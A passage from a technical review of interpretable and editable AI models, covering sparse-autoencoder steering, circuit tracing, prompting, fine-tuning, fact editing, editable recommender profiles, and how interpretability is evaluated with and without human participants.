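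The researchers measured steerability by giving a vision-language model a blank white image, fixing one feature at a high value and asking for a one-word description of the image. A feature labelled "dog" scored well if the answer was close in meaning to "dog". They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all features.

| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.84% | 19.87% |
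| Low interpretability | 25.03% | 36.26% |

About 81 per cent of the features therefore fell short on at least one measure. That figure depends on the researchers' use of the average as the cutoff, which always leaves many features below it. The relationship between interpretability and steerability is more informative. About 49 per cent of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 41 per cent of the others, so a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will change the output.

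The feature that a user wants may also be missing. This autoencoder was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but it lacked 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts in two lists drawn up for that collection. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore deleted the weakest features and added a concept layer trained on a list that the user supplies. These changes raised their interpretability measures by 32.1 per cent and their steerability measures by 14.5 per cent on average. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, suggests that scientists could supply a list of physical states or conditions for their own experimental data.

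### Tracing one feature to the next

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model but not how they arose. *Circuit tracing* tries to connect features to the earlier ones that produced them. Researchers first train *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In the most developed version, a feature can also directly help reproduce the output of every later MLP layer. The researchers then replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoders and follow one prompt through the resulting model.

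Researchers keep the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, so each feature's direct contribution to another is its strength multiplied by a constant. If a feature for missed payments has a strength of 2 and its link to a feature for unreliable borrowers is 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to that feature. The links form a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

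The graph can be exact for a given prompt, but only because the researchers add a correction at each layer for the transcoders' errors. In a test on an 18-layer model, the substitute model without these corrections and the fixed attention patterns had the same top choice of next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. The graph also cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Training the transcoders for a model with nine billion weights took about 3,800 hours on H100 chips. Each new prompt also needs a new graph, which people usually have to prune before they can read it.

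Even careful work on tiny networks has needed repeated correction. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained how small networks solved a problem in group theory. A second team found that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. They also report that AI agents investigating other models have not clearly benefited from current tools for reading activations. Such tools can help people guess what a model might be doing, but a bank could not use them to rule out that its system takes race into account.

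### Prompts and standing instructions

Anyone can change a language model's behaviour by typing a prompt. A company offering a model to customers can also write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so deleting the prompt restores the original behaviour. Instructions can cover almost anything, including matters that no builder thought to list as a concept.

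Precision depends on how well the model follows instructions, which has improved as models have become more capable. According to Barez and colleagues, models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, where earlier turns can keep them in an established pattern. A standing instruction also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so other users may find wording that gets around it and brings back the behavior it suppressed.

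An instruction can have unintended effects that its wording does not show in advance. For example, a bank that tells its assistant to keep answers short may find that the assistant leaves out a warning about fees.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples. It requires examples of the desired behaviour and either access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them, which reduces the cost. The effects of fine-tuning last without taking up space in every prompt.

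Whoever fine-tunes a model chooses the examples but not what the model learns from them. If a bank trains a model on its past refusal letters to match their tone, the model may also learn to give vague reasons, as the letters do. Fine-tuning can also disturb earlier training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing the underlying ability. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring the behaviour back, especially if the learning rate or number of training steps is badly chosen.

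A developer can get a more lasting result by leaving material out of the original training data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models with 6.9 billion weights were trained on data without text relevant to biological weapons. The models remained resistant to learning the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it. But only someone who trains a model from the beginning can make this change.

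### Editing stored facts

Suppose a bank's assistant keeps naming the former chief executive when asked who runs the bank. Fact editing is meant to replace that one association in the model's weights. ROME, the best-known method, first selects a layer to edit. It adds noise to the question until the model no longer produces the old name, then restores the original activations of one MLP layer at a time. It edits the layer whose restoration does the most to bring the old name back.

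ROME then changes one of that layer's weight matrices, W, by adding the product of a column u and a row vᵀ. For any input x to the matrix, the new output is

$$(W+uv^\top)x=Wx+(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

The vector u contains the change that produces the new name, and v determines which inputs receive it. If v·x is 1 for the question about the chief executive, that question gets the full change. An unrelated input gets none of the change if its v·x is 0, but 30 per cent of it if its v·x is 0.3. The edit is therefore precise only if v·x is close to 1 for the intended question and close to 0 for almost every other input.

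ROME and a successor, MEMIT, had substantial side effects on models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods, including AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced these effects and made the edits more effective. All of these methods require access to the model's weights and some expertise, so in practice they are tools for developers. They can also insert false facts as easily as correct them.

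Editing one association does not, by itself, update everything that follows from it. The assistant might name the new chief executive but still describe the old one's career when a customer asks where the bank's chief executive used to work. Searching for the right layer does not solve this problem, because a model may store the same information in several places.

A related method, PISCES, is designed to delete a whole subject instead of changing a single fact. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the subject, then alters the weights that produce them. Barez and colleagues report that it reduces the model's accuracy on the subject nearly to chance while preserving general abilities, although some prompts may still bring out part of the deleted knowledge.

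### Steering compared with prompting

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs and, unlike an edit to stored facts, leaves its weights unchanged. For example, to make a medical assistant less likely to abandon sound advice when a patient objects, a developer can collect pairs of texts, one in which the assistant keeps to its advice and one in which it gives in. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of text is a direction, and the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations at every step. This requires access to the running model. A direction found with one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and it can stop working without any sign.

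Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

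$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/b+1/c},$$

which is 0 whenever any of the ratings is 0.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.715 | 1.074 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.712 | 0.771 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
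| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

The autoencoder features did very badly. They scored about 0.167, the same as a method that gave a perfect answer one time in twelve and failed completely the rest of the time. Prompting gained far more from the larger model than any other method did.

The concepts came from the autoencoders' own list of labelled features, which should have helped the autoencoders. But the labels may have been poor, since the automated system that wrote them tended to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. As in the image study, a feature that responds to a concept is not necessarily a good way to produce it.

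With every method the researchers used, stronger steering also made answers less relevant to the request. Users of these methods have to decide how much of the model's usefulness to give up to make the concept more prominent in its answers.

### Replies to AxBench

Several later papers argue that the features did badly because researchers had chosen the wrong ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an output score, which measures whether activating it makes the expected words more likely. Dropping the features with low scores raised the rate of successful steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are not the best set for steering. This may be partly because an autoencoder often splits a concept among several similar features, so ranking features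 by that link can leave out useful ones.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the most direct reply. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each one. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

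This shows that some features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests. The comparison with LoRA is less certain, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. The new tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. Choosing the best matches also differs from meeting a user's request. The method may work for someone who wants more baseball in the text, but it doesn't help with a concept that has no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

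Some features hardly respond to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features that its researchers had already selected for being relevant and having some effect on the output. In one layer of a model with nine billion weights, 2.7 per cent of these features failed to reach the steering threshold at any strength tried, and in a much later layer, 46 per cent failed.

Another reply is to train the steering direction instead of taking it from an autoencoder. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by several of the AxBench researchers, does this with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and significantly narrows the gap with prompting on four sizes of Gemma model. It also reports that when the aim was to keep a concept out of the text, the trained directions withstood attacks that defeated a written instruction. A company that needs to block a subject may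 therefore have a reason to use steering, even if a prompt works better with cooperative users.

The wider literature is more favourable to steering than AxBench is. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 24 papers that compared prompting with methods that work on a model's internal representations. The internal methods were more effective in 75 per cent of cases and often did less harm to the model's other abilities. Researchers introducing a steering method may put less effort into the prompts they compare it with, which could explain part of the difference. The kind of task also matters, because AxBench tests concrete subjects that are easy to ask for, whereas a tendency such as giving way under pressure may be harder to remove by instruction. The evidence still favours prompting for adding a subject to a text,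 and Guide Labs' tests of Steerling-8B showed no clear advantage for steering.

### Recommenders with an editable profile

Developers can also put a readable control in front of an opaque system. A typical film recommender learns a list of numbers for each user from past ratings and uses it to rank films. The user cannot read this list and can change it only by rating more films. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), by Radlinski and colleagues, proposed replacing the numbers with a short text, such as "enjoys slow crime dramas and dislikes musicals". One part of the system writes the text from the user's history, and another ranks films using only the text. The user can correct the text at any time.

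A text profile of the user is a concept bottleneck made of ordinary sentences. As with other concept bottlenecks, missing information is a weakness, because the recommendations can be only as good as the text. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) builds the profile from the user's own reviews, which gives the system more information and keeps the user's vocabulary, but many people never write reviews.

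Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, found that relying on the text alone caused a substantial drop in accuracy. Their system therefore combines the text with the usual numbers. GPT-4 Turbo writes a summary of about 200 words from up to 50 of the user's ratings, and a smaller language model converts it into a list of numbers, z_s. A standard recommender produces its own list, z_r, from the ratings. The system then ranks films from a mixture,

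$$z=\alpha z_s+(1-\alpha)z_r,$$

where α is 1 for the text alone and 0 for the ratings alone. Mixing makes sense only if the two lists use the same scales, so training penalises differences between them. With text and ratings combined, the system was more accurate than each of the three opaque recommenders that Penaloza and colleagues built it on. Readers of the profile therefore gave up no accuracy, but they could no longer see everything that determined their recommendations.

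The rating history acts like the residual in a concept bottleneck. Suppose one number in each list represents a taste for horror films and is +2 in both. A user who no longer likes horror edits her profile, which changes the number from the text to −2. With α at 1, the mixture is also −2. With α at 0.5, it is 0 because her old ratings cancel the edit, and with α at 0.25, it is still +1. She can raise α to give her edit more weight, but she loses some of the accuracy that her history provides.

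Penaloza and colleagues tested control in three ways. They had GPT rewrite summaries to swap a user's favourite and least favourite genres, make small edits meant to raise one film's rank, and steer the mixed system with a short phrase. They report that the recommendations responded in all three tests. However, no real users took part, and people may write less helpful edits than a language model does. Raising one film's rank also does not show which other films moved, and a user cannot calculate that beforehand.

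Penaloza and colleagues found that GPT could write two significantly different profiles for the same user, particularly from a long history, so they limited the number of ratings. The profile a user reads is therefore one of several that the system might have written.

*SteerEval* (2026), however, notes that most earlier studies found text-based recommenders about as accurate as existing systems, or sometimes better, with a possible advantage for new users. The findings may differ partly because the systems had different amounts of user history. A paragraph can include nearly everything useful about someone who has rated only five films, but it has to leave out a lot about someone who has rated 500.

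### Knowing the effect in advance

Unlike an ordinary prompt, a profile like this shows the user what she is changing. But neither makes a model user-modifiable in the strict sense, because neither lets her know the effect of a change beforehand. When the bank cut its card's deduction for high debts, it could work out every new score in advance. If it tells a language model to give less weight to high debts, the model may approve more applicants who have them. It may also penalize missed payments less, or follow the instruction for some applicants and not for others.

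The bank can test the new instruction instead of calculating its effect. It could run 300 past applications with and without the instruction and look for decisions that changed when they should not have. If it finds none, it can be 95 per cent confident that the instruction wrongly changes less than about 1 per cent of decisions, since a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one such change in 95 per cent of tests. This holds only for applications like the ones tested, and only until the provider updates the model. Even if the test finds no unintended changes, a bank with 100,000 applicants a year could still make almost 1,000 unintended decisions annually.

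The card is predictable because it can take so little into account. It has no term for letters, so if an applicant encloses one showing that her missed payment was the bank's mistake, a clerk has to notice it and overrule the score. A user can instruct a language model to consider such letters by adding one sentence to the prompt, though the clerk would still have to check whether forged letters also affect the model's assessment.

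## How interpretable-by-design models are evaluated

A bank can show that its scorecard is predictable by doing the arithmetic, but it needs experiments with people to find out whether its loan officers understand the card, notice its mistakes or make better decisions with it. However, much of the evidence for readable models comes from measurements that involve no users.

### Three levels of test

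*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of interpretability into three levels, based on whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

*Functionally grounded* tests involve no human participants. Researchers instead calculate a proxy, a formal measure that stands in for interpretability. Examples include the number of terms on a scorecard, the number of edges in a circuit, and the four metrics that Guide Labs reports for Steerling-8B. Proxies are inexpensive and anyone can recalculate them, but they cannot show by themselves that anybody understands the model. A card with five obscure blood tests has fewer terms than a card with eight everyday questions, but most patients would find it harder to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

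Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, try to build people's understanding into the proxy. They asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about smoking. They then took the ten features that best predicted the outcome, kept the five that the volunteers understood best, and trained models on those. They report that accuracy stayed high and that the explanations look clearer. However, the volunteers rated their own understanding and were not the people who would use such a model. The researchers leave testing the explanations with users to future work.

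*Human-grounded* tests give people a simplified task. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. For example, someone with the bank's card could work out that an applicant with 35 points would qualify if she brought her debts below 40 per cent of her income. Lay people can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit hundreds of participants cheaply. The tests measure whether people can follow a model, but not whether a loan officer who can follow it will make better loans.

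In *application-grounded* tests, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. These tests measure what the builders of a readable model usually promise, but they are slow and expensive, and the results may not carry over to another hospital or disease. Doshi-Velez and Kim say these tests should also include explanations written by people, to show how much a good explanation could help. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, found that researchers in that field rarely ran such tests.

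The right test also depends on why somebody wants a readable model. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need one when they cannot fully write down what they want from the system. For example, a bank may want its lending to be fair but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance. An experiment that measures only how many good loans the bank's officers make would miss the benefit of reading the model and noticing an unfair term.

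### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a transparent model more sensibly than an opaque one. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear regression.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. A fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same flats and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed between those groups. After ten practice flats, each person judged 12 new ones. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

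People who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. This is unsurprising, since the model simply added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. On ordinary flats this cost them accuracy, because people in every group would on average have done better by copying the model. (The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so a smaller difference is still possible.)

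The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not, so transparency made them worse at correcting a large error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction in either experiment.

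This has two plausible explanations. The extra numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the odd layout. Alternatively, people who understood the model had already guessed it would predict a high price, and might have anchored on that guess when estimating the price themselves.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

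$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|},$$

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.1 million has a weight of 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. This time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's errors.

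The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients once again did worse than those who didn't, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain the problem. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Too much information on the screen therefore seems the likelier cause, and a bank could reduce the problem by flagging unusual applications or by asking officers for their own view first.

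The participants were lay people who briefly used one linear model, so the results may not apply to a doctor who uses the same card every day. The experiments also show a benefit of transparency that the participants' scores do not capture. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd flats by reading the coefficients and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price. As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, transparency helped the people who inspected the model before anyone used it. An officer handling one case after another has less time to look for such problems.

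The first experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on questionnaires. Participants with the simple visible model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than those with the complex hidden model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

### School and property workers

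*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies of people with some knowledge of the subject. In one, 168 people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether a student would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in property rental and leasing used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest, with or without SHAP explanations.

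For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and then named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance on either task did not differ significantly between the readable models and the forests. In both studies, people did best at predicting the output of a forest. They also rated the readable models as more confusing than the forests.

The decision tree did worst on the question about the most important feature. Despite detailed instructions, participants often chose the feature at the top of the tree, even when another feature mattered more.

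This is weaker evidence that opaque models are easy to understand. Each participant predicted only one output per model, and people can often do that from common sense. A teacher may expect a model to predict that a student with several past failures will fail again, without knowing how the model works. Every participant also saw a summary of which features mattered most to the model, which revealed much of the answer to the second question. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of that question confused some people, who instead named the feature that mattered most for the individual case. With about 160 answers per model type, each study could also easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

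The researchers suggest that opaque models may often be both the most accurate and the easiest for users to understand. However, participants worked with a random forest, not XGBoost, which was the most accurate opaque model. Among the quarter of houses each model ranked highest, XGBoost was correct for 85 per cent, while the random forest and the decision tree were each correct for 78 per cent. In the school data, the random forest tied with linear regression at 70 per cent.

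Users are meant to change a user-modifiable model as well as read it, and neither of these sets of experiments tested whether people could change one. The studies of hand-edited trees and hospital models did test this, but they reported how the edits affected the models, not whether doctors treated patients better. The experiment with radiologists and saliency maps was closer to an application-grounded test, but it used an opaque system.

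### Do Steerling's concept names make sense?

Users of language models with a concept layer rely on the concepts' names, so evaluations of these models also need to test the names. Guide Labs produced the 33,732 names in Steerling-8B by using a language model to tag passages of text, grouping similar tags, and having a language model name each group. A language model can give a plausible-sounding name to a meaningless group, and another language model may then approve it. Guide Labs therefore tested a sample of the names on people, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes.

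The study used lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with a given concept. Guide Labs ranked each word w for concept c by

$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "lease" makes up one word in 500 in passages about tenant–landlord law but one in 10,000 overall, its lift is 20. Nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list they were given and rated how clearly its words formed a single concept. The rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 55 per cent of responses, and 1 or 2 in 17 per cent.

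Eight people then rated how well several candidate names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. The table shows all 1,025 ratings.

| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Written by another participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
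| Name of a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The machine-written names did better than the human ones and much better than the wrong ones. In a direct comparison, a machine-written name had a 62 per cent chance of beating a human one. The machine-written names' average advantage was about 0.5 points for the clearer word lists but only 0.22 for the least clear. This is some evidence that the names describe real patterns in the text, since a model that only sounded plausible should have had a similar advantage on every list.

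The comparison with people was not quite equal. Participants had only the word list, while the language model typically had 50 to 100 tags from each group. Some concepts also needed specialist knowledge that the participants may not have had. Raters also gave a fair amount of credit to names that were close but wrong, as the 2.72 for names with similar meanings shows.

The study validates the names as descriptions of groups of text, but it does not test whether the variables inside Steerling-8B match those names. The word lists came from labelled passages, so the ratings did not depend on Steerling's weights. If Guide Labs had shuffled the names among the model's concept variables, every rating would have been the same, but a user who turned up the "tenant–landlord law" variable might have got text about fishing.

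Guide Labs' known concept alignment metric, which uses the tokens that each concept makes more likely, comes closer to testing the variables, but a language model does the rating. Guide Labs argues that the human study supports using such a judge, since both involve deciding whether a set of words fits a name. But the participants did not rate the token lists, so the study does not show how often they would agree with the judge about those lists.

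A good match between a concept's tokens and its name does not show that the variable becomes active in the right passages or that changing it has the expected effect. Researchers could test the effect with a version of counterfactual simulation, in which people see a concept's name and two continuations of the same text and say which one was written with the concept turned up. They would also need to test many more concepts, because 34 is only about one in a thousand of those in the model. Guide Labs says that the study does not certify individual concepts and that some uses may need further checks.

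### Rebuilding predictions from an explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a test like forward simulation, but without human participants. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to reconstruct the model's predictions from the explanation alone.

They turn each explanation into a set of curves, one per feature. For a *partial dependence plot*, they set every patient's age to 70, say, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other ages. For SHAP, they group patients of similar age and average the SHAP values for age within each group. They then add up the curves for a new case x:

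$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Here c_j is the curve for feature j, and α₀ sets the overall level. Nothing else is adjusted to improve the fit, so the result depends on the explanation and not on a second round of learning. Suppose α₀ is 0.30, a patient's age adds 0.10, and her blood pressure subtracts 0.03. The reconstruction is then 0.37. If the black box predicted 0.45 for her, the reconstruction is 0.08 too low.

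Selbæk and Hammer tested four kinds of opaque model on 13 real data sets. In the table, R² measures how closely the reconstruction matches the black box's predictions on new cases, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. AUC measures how well a model predicts the actual yes-or-no outcome.

| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
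| Black box (average of four kinds) | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | – | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence plots | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

(Accumulated local effects are a variant of partial dependence plots that avoids unrealistic combinations of features.) Shuffling the values along each curve pushed R² below zero for every method, so the test responds to what the explanation contains.

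Whether partial dependence or SHAP performs better depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial data sets with independent features, but better on 12 of the 13 real data sets, where features are dependent.

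### Why Selbæk and Hammer lean against Rudin

Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, the black boxes were more accurate than the additive model by 0.017 AUC. The predictor built from SHAP came within 0.005 of the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a user could keep the black box's extra accuracy, read its explanations, and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. They add that this does not settle the debate, because it does not address whether people can audit or contest a decision.

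The conclusion relies on the AUC column, which measures how much the explanations reveal about the task. Rudin's objection concerns how well they describe the model, for which the R² column is more relevant. Even SHAP's curves leave about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions unexplained, while an additive model's own curves describe its predictions completely. The unexplained fifth may include the reason the model refused a particular applicant, which is what she wants to know.

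The user also cannot change the black box by editing its explanation, such as by flattening the SHAP curve for asthma, whereas a doctor who flattens the asthma curve in an additive model changes the model's predictions.

The choice of data also affects the results. Selbæk and Hammer removed one data set because one model's partial dependence reconstruction was so bad that it dominated the averages. They disclose this, and it makes sense for comparing methods on average, but a hospital using that model would have had a very misleading explanation. They also left out a credit data set because most of its columns had only two values. The AUC figures therefore come from eight data sets, none about lending. Their additive model also had no pair terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap.

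The study's results on other proxies are less open to dispute. The researchers deliberately damaged explanations, by adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, and checked how often each measure gave the original a better score than the damaged version. Their own measure did so 96.7 per cent of the time, and an established one, faithfulness correlation, did so 98.0 per cent of the time. Two measures of simplicity, sparseness and complexity, did so only 34.6 and 32.4 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and random noise often makes a few features stand out.

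A shorter post-hoc explanation can therefore be worse than a longer one. A scorecard avoids this problem because its terms are the model and cannot misdescribe it. But neither simplicity nor a high R² shows that a person can use an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that a method spreading its information over 40 features could do well on their test and still be useless in practice.

### What a fair test would need

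None of these studies compares a model that users can edit with the systems a bank might choose instead. A fair test for lending could compare an EBM, a boosted-tree model with SHAP explanations, and a general-purpose language model with the bank's lending policy in its prompt. The language model belongs in the comparison because many banks could set one up without training anything, and because prompting has done at least as well as steering in most direct tests of adding a concept to text.

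The EBM and the boosted trees should have the same training records, features and amount of computation for tuning. The language model's original training cannot match theirs, but the bank can give each team the same budget, preparation time and past cases to learn from. To test a language model with a concept layer, developers should also train a matched model without the layer, then let users prompt both. Steerling-8B has no such matched model.

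Real loan officers should review the applications at their normal pace. Some would give their own judgement before seeing the model's, since this may help people catch errors. Each officer should judge many applications, including some on which the model is badly wrong. The researchers should record the officers' decisions as well as their confidence.

The officers should then change the system. Suppose the bank decides to stop penalising applicants for gaps in employment due to parental leave. An officer edits a curve in the EBM, asks a developer to retrain the boosted trees, or rewrites the language model's prompt. Before anyone runs the new version, she marks which of 1,000 test applications she expects to get a different result. If she marks 60 and 75 change, including 55 that she marked, 92 per cent of the changes she expected happened (55 of 60). But she had not marked 27 per cent of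 the applications that changed (20 of 75).

With the EBM, software could calculate every change exactly, and the officer should be free to use that software, because exact calculation is one of the model's main advantages. But an officer might predict the effect of an edit perfectly and still have edited the wrong term, or missed a second term that penalises the same people. The test therefore also has to measure whether the edit did what the bank wanted. A separate panel could decide beforehand which applications the new policy ought to affect.

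A language model may also give different answers to the same application under the same prompt. The researchers should run the old prompt twice and count how many decisions differ. If 20 of the 1,000 decisions differ between identical runs, a new prompt that changes 30 may have had little effect of its own.

Such a test would have to be large. If officers catch 60 per cent of serious errors with one system and 70 per cent with another, researchers need about 350 independent judgements per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because judgements by the same officer tend to be similar and so are not independent. A smaller first step is to run only the editing task with a few dozen officers, using past applications so that no real borrower is put at risk.

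## How readable models come to depend on opaque ones

Many readable models now involve an opaque one in their construction or use, so a scorecard and a language model are not always alternatives for a bank. A pretrained network may label the readable model's training data or calculate its inputs. A language model may write the readable model, explain it to customers or decide when to apply it. The opaque model's job determines what the user has to take on trust.

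### Concepts that pretrained models name and score

Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labellers with two pretrained models. One of them, GPT-3, first lists the features that matter for recognising each class. Software then deletes long phrases and near-duplicates. It also deletes phrases too close to a class name, because a concept called "goldfinch" would not explain why the model classified a bird as a goldfinch.

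Next, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scores how well each phrase fits each training image. A new layer on top of an existing image network learns to imitate these scores. For concept j, training maximises

$$\text{sim}_j=\cos\bigl(\bar q_j^{\,3},\,\bar P_j^{\,3}\bigr),$$

where q_j lists the new layer's scores for the concept on all the training images and P_j lists CLIP's. The bars mean that both lists are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing makes the strongest matches count most, since a score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. The method drops concepts that the layer cannot imitate well. Finally, a last layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores, using only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

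The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly. The middle column is for a model with an equally sparse last layer but no named concepts.

| Data set | Ordinary network | Sparse last layer, unnamed features | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 88.8 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Bird species | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
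| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |

The label-free models needed nobody to label concepts, and they scored between 2.4 and 5.0 points lower than ordinary networks. But training only made their score for "hooked bill" resemble CLIP's score for that phrase, so the user has to trust that CLIP recognises hooked bills.

### Random words in place of descriptions

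High accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the meaning of the descriptions. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler use of CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. Earlier researchers had improved its accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the results. On eight data sets, the descriptions raised average accuracy from 57.34 to 58.56 per cent. When Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud", average accuracy was 58.57 per cent.

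With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over many phrasings of the same class name. Accuracy fell when the researchers used only the best-fitting description instead of the average, which is hard to explain if CLIP was using what the descriptions meant.

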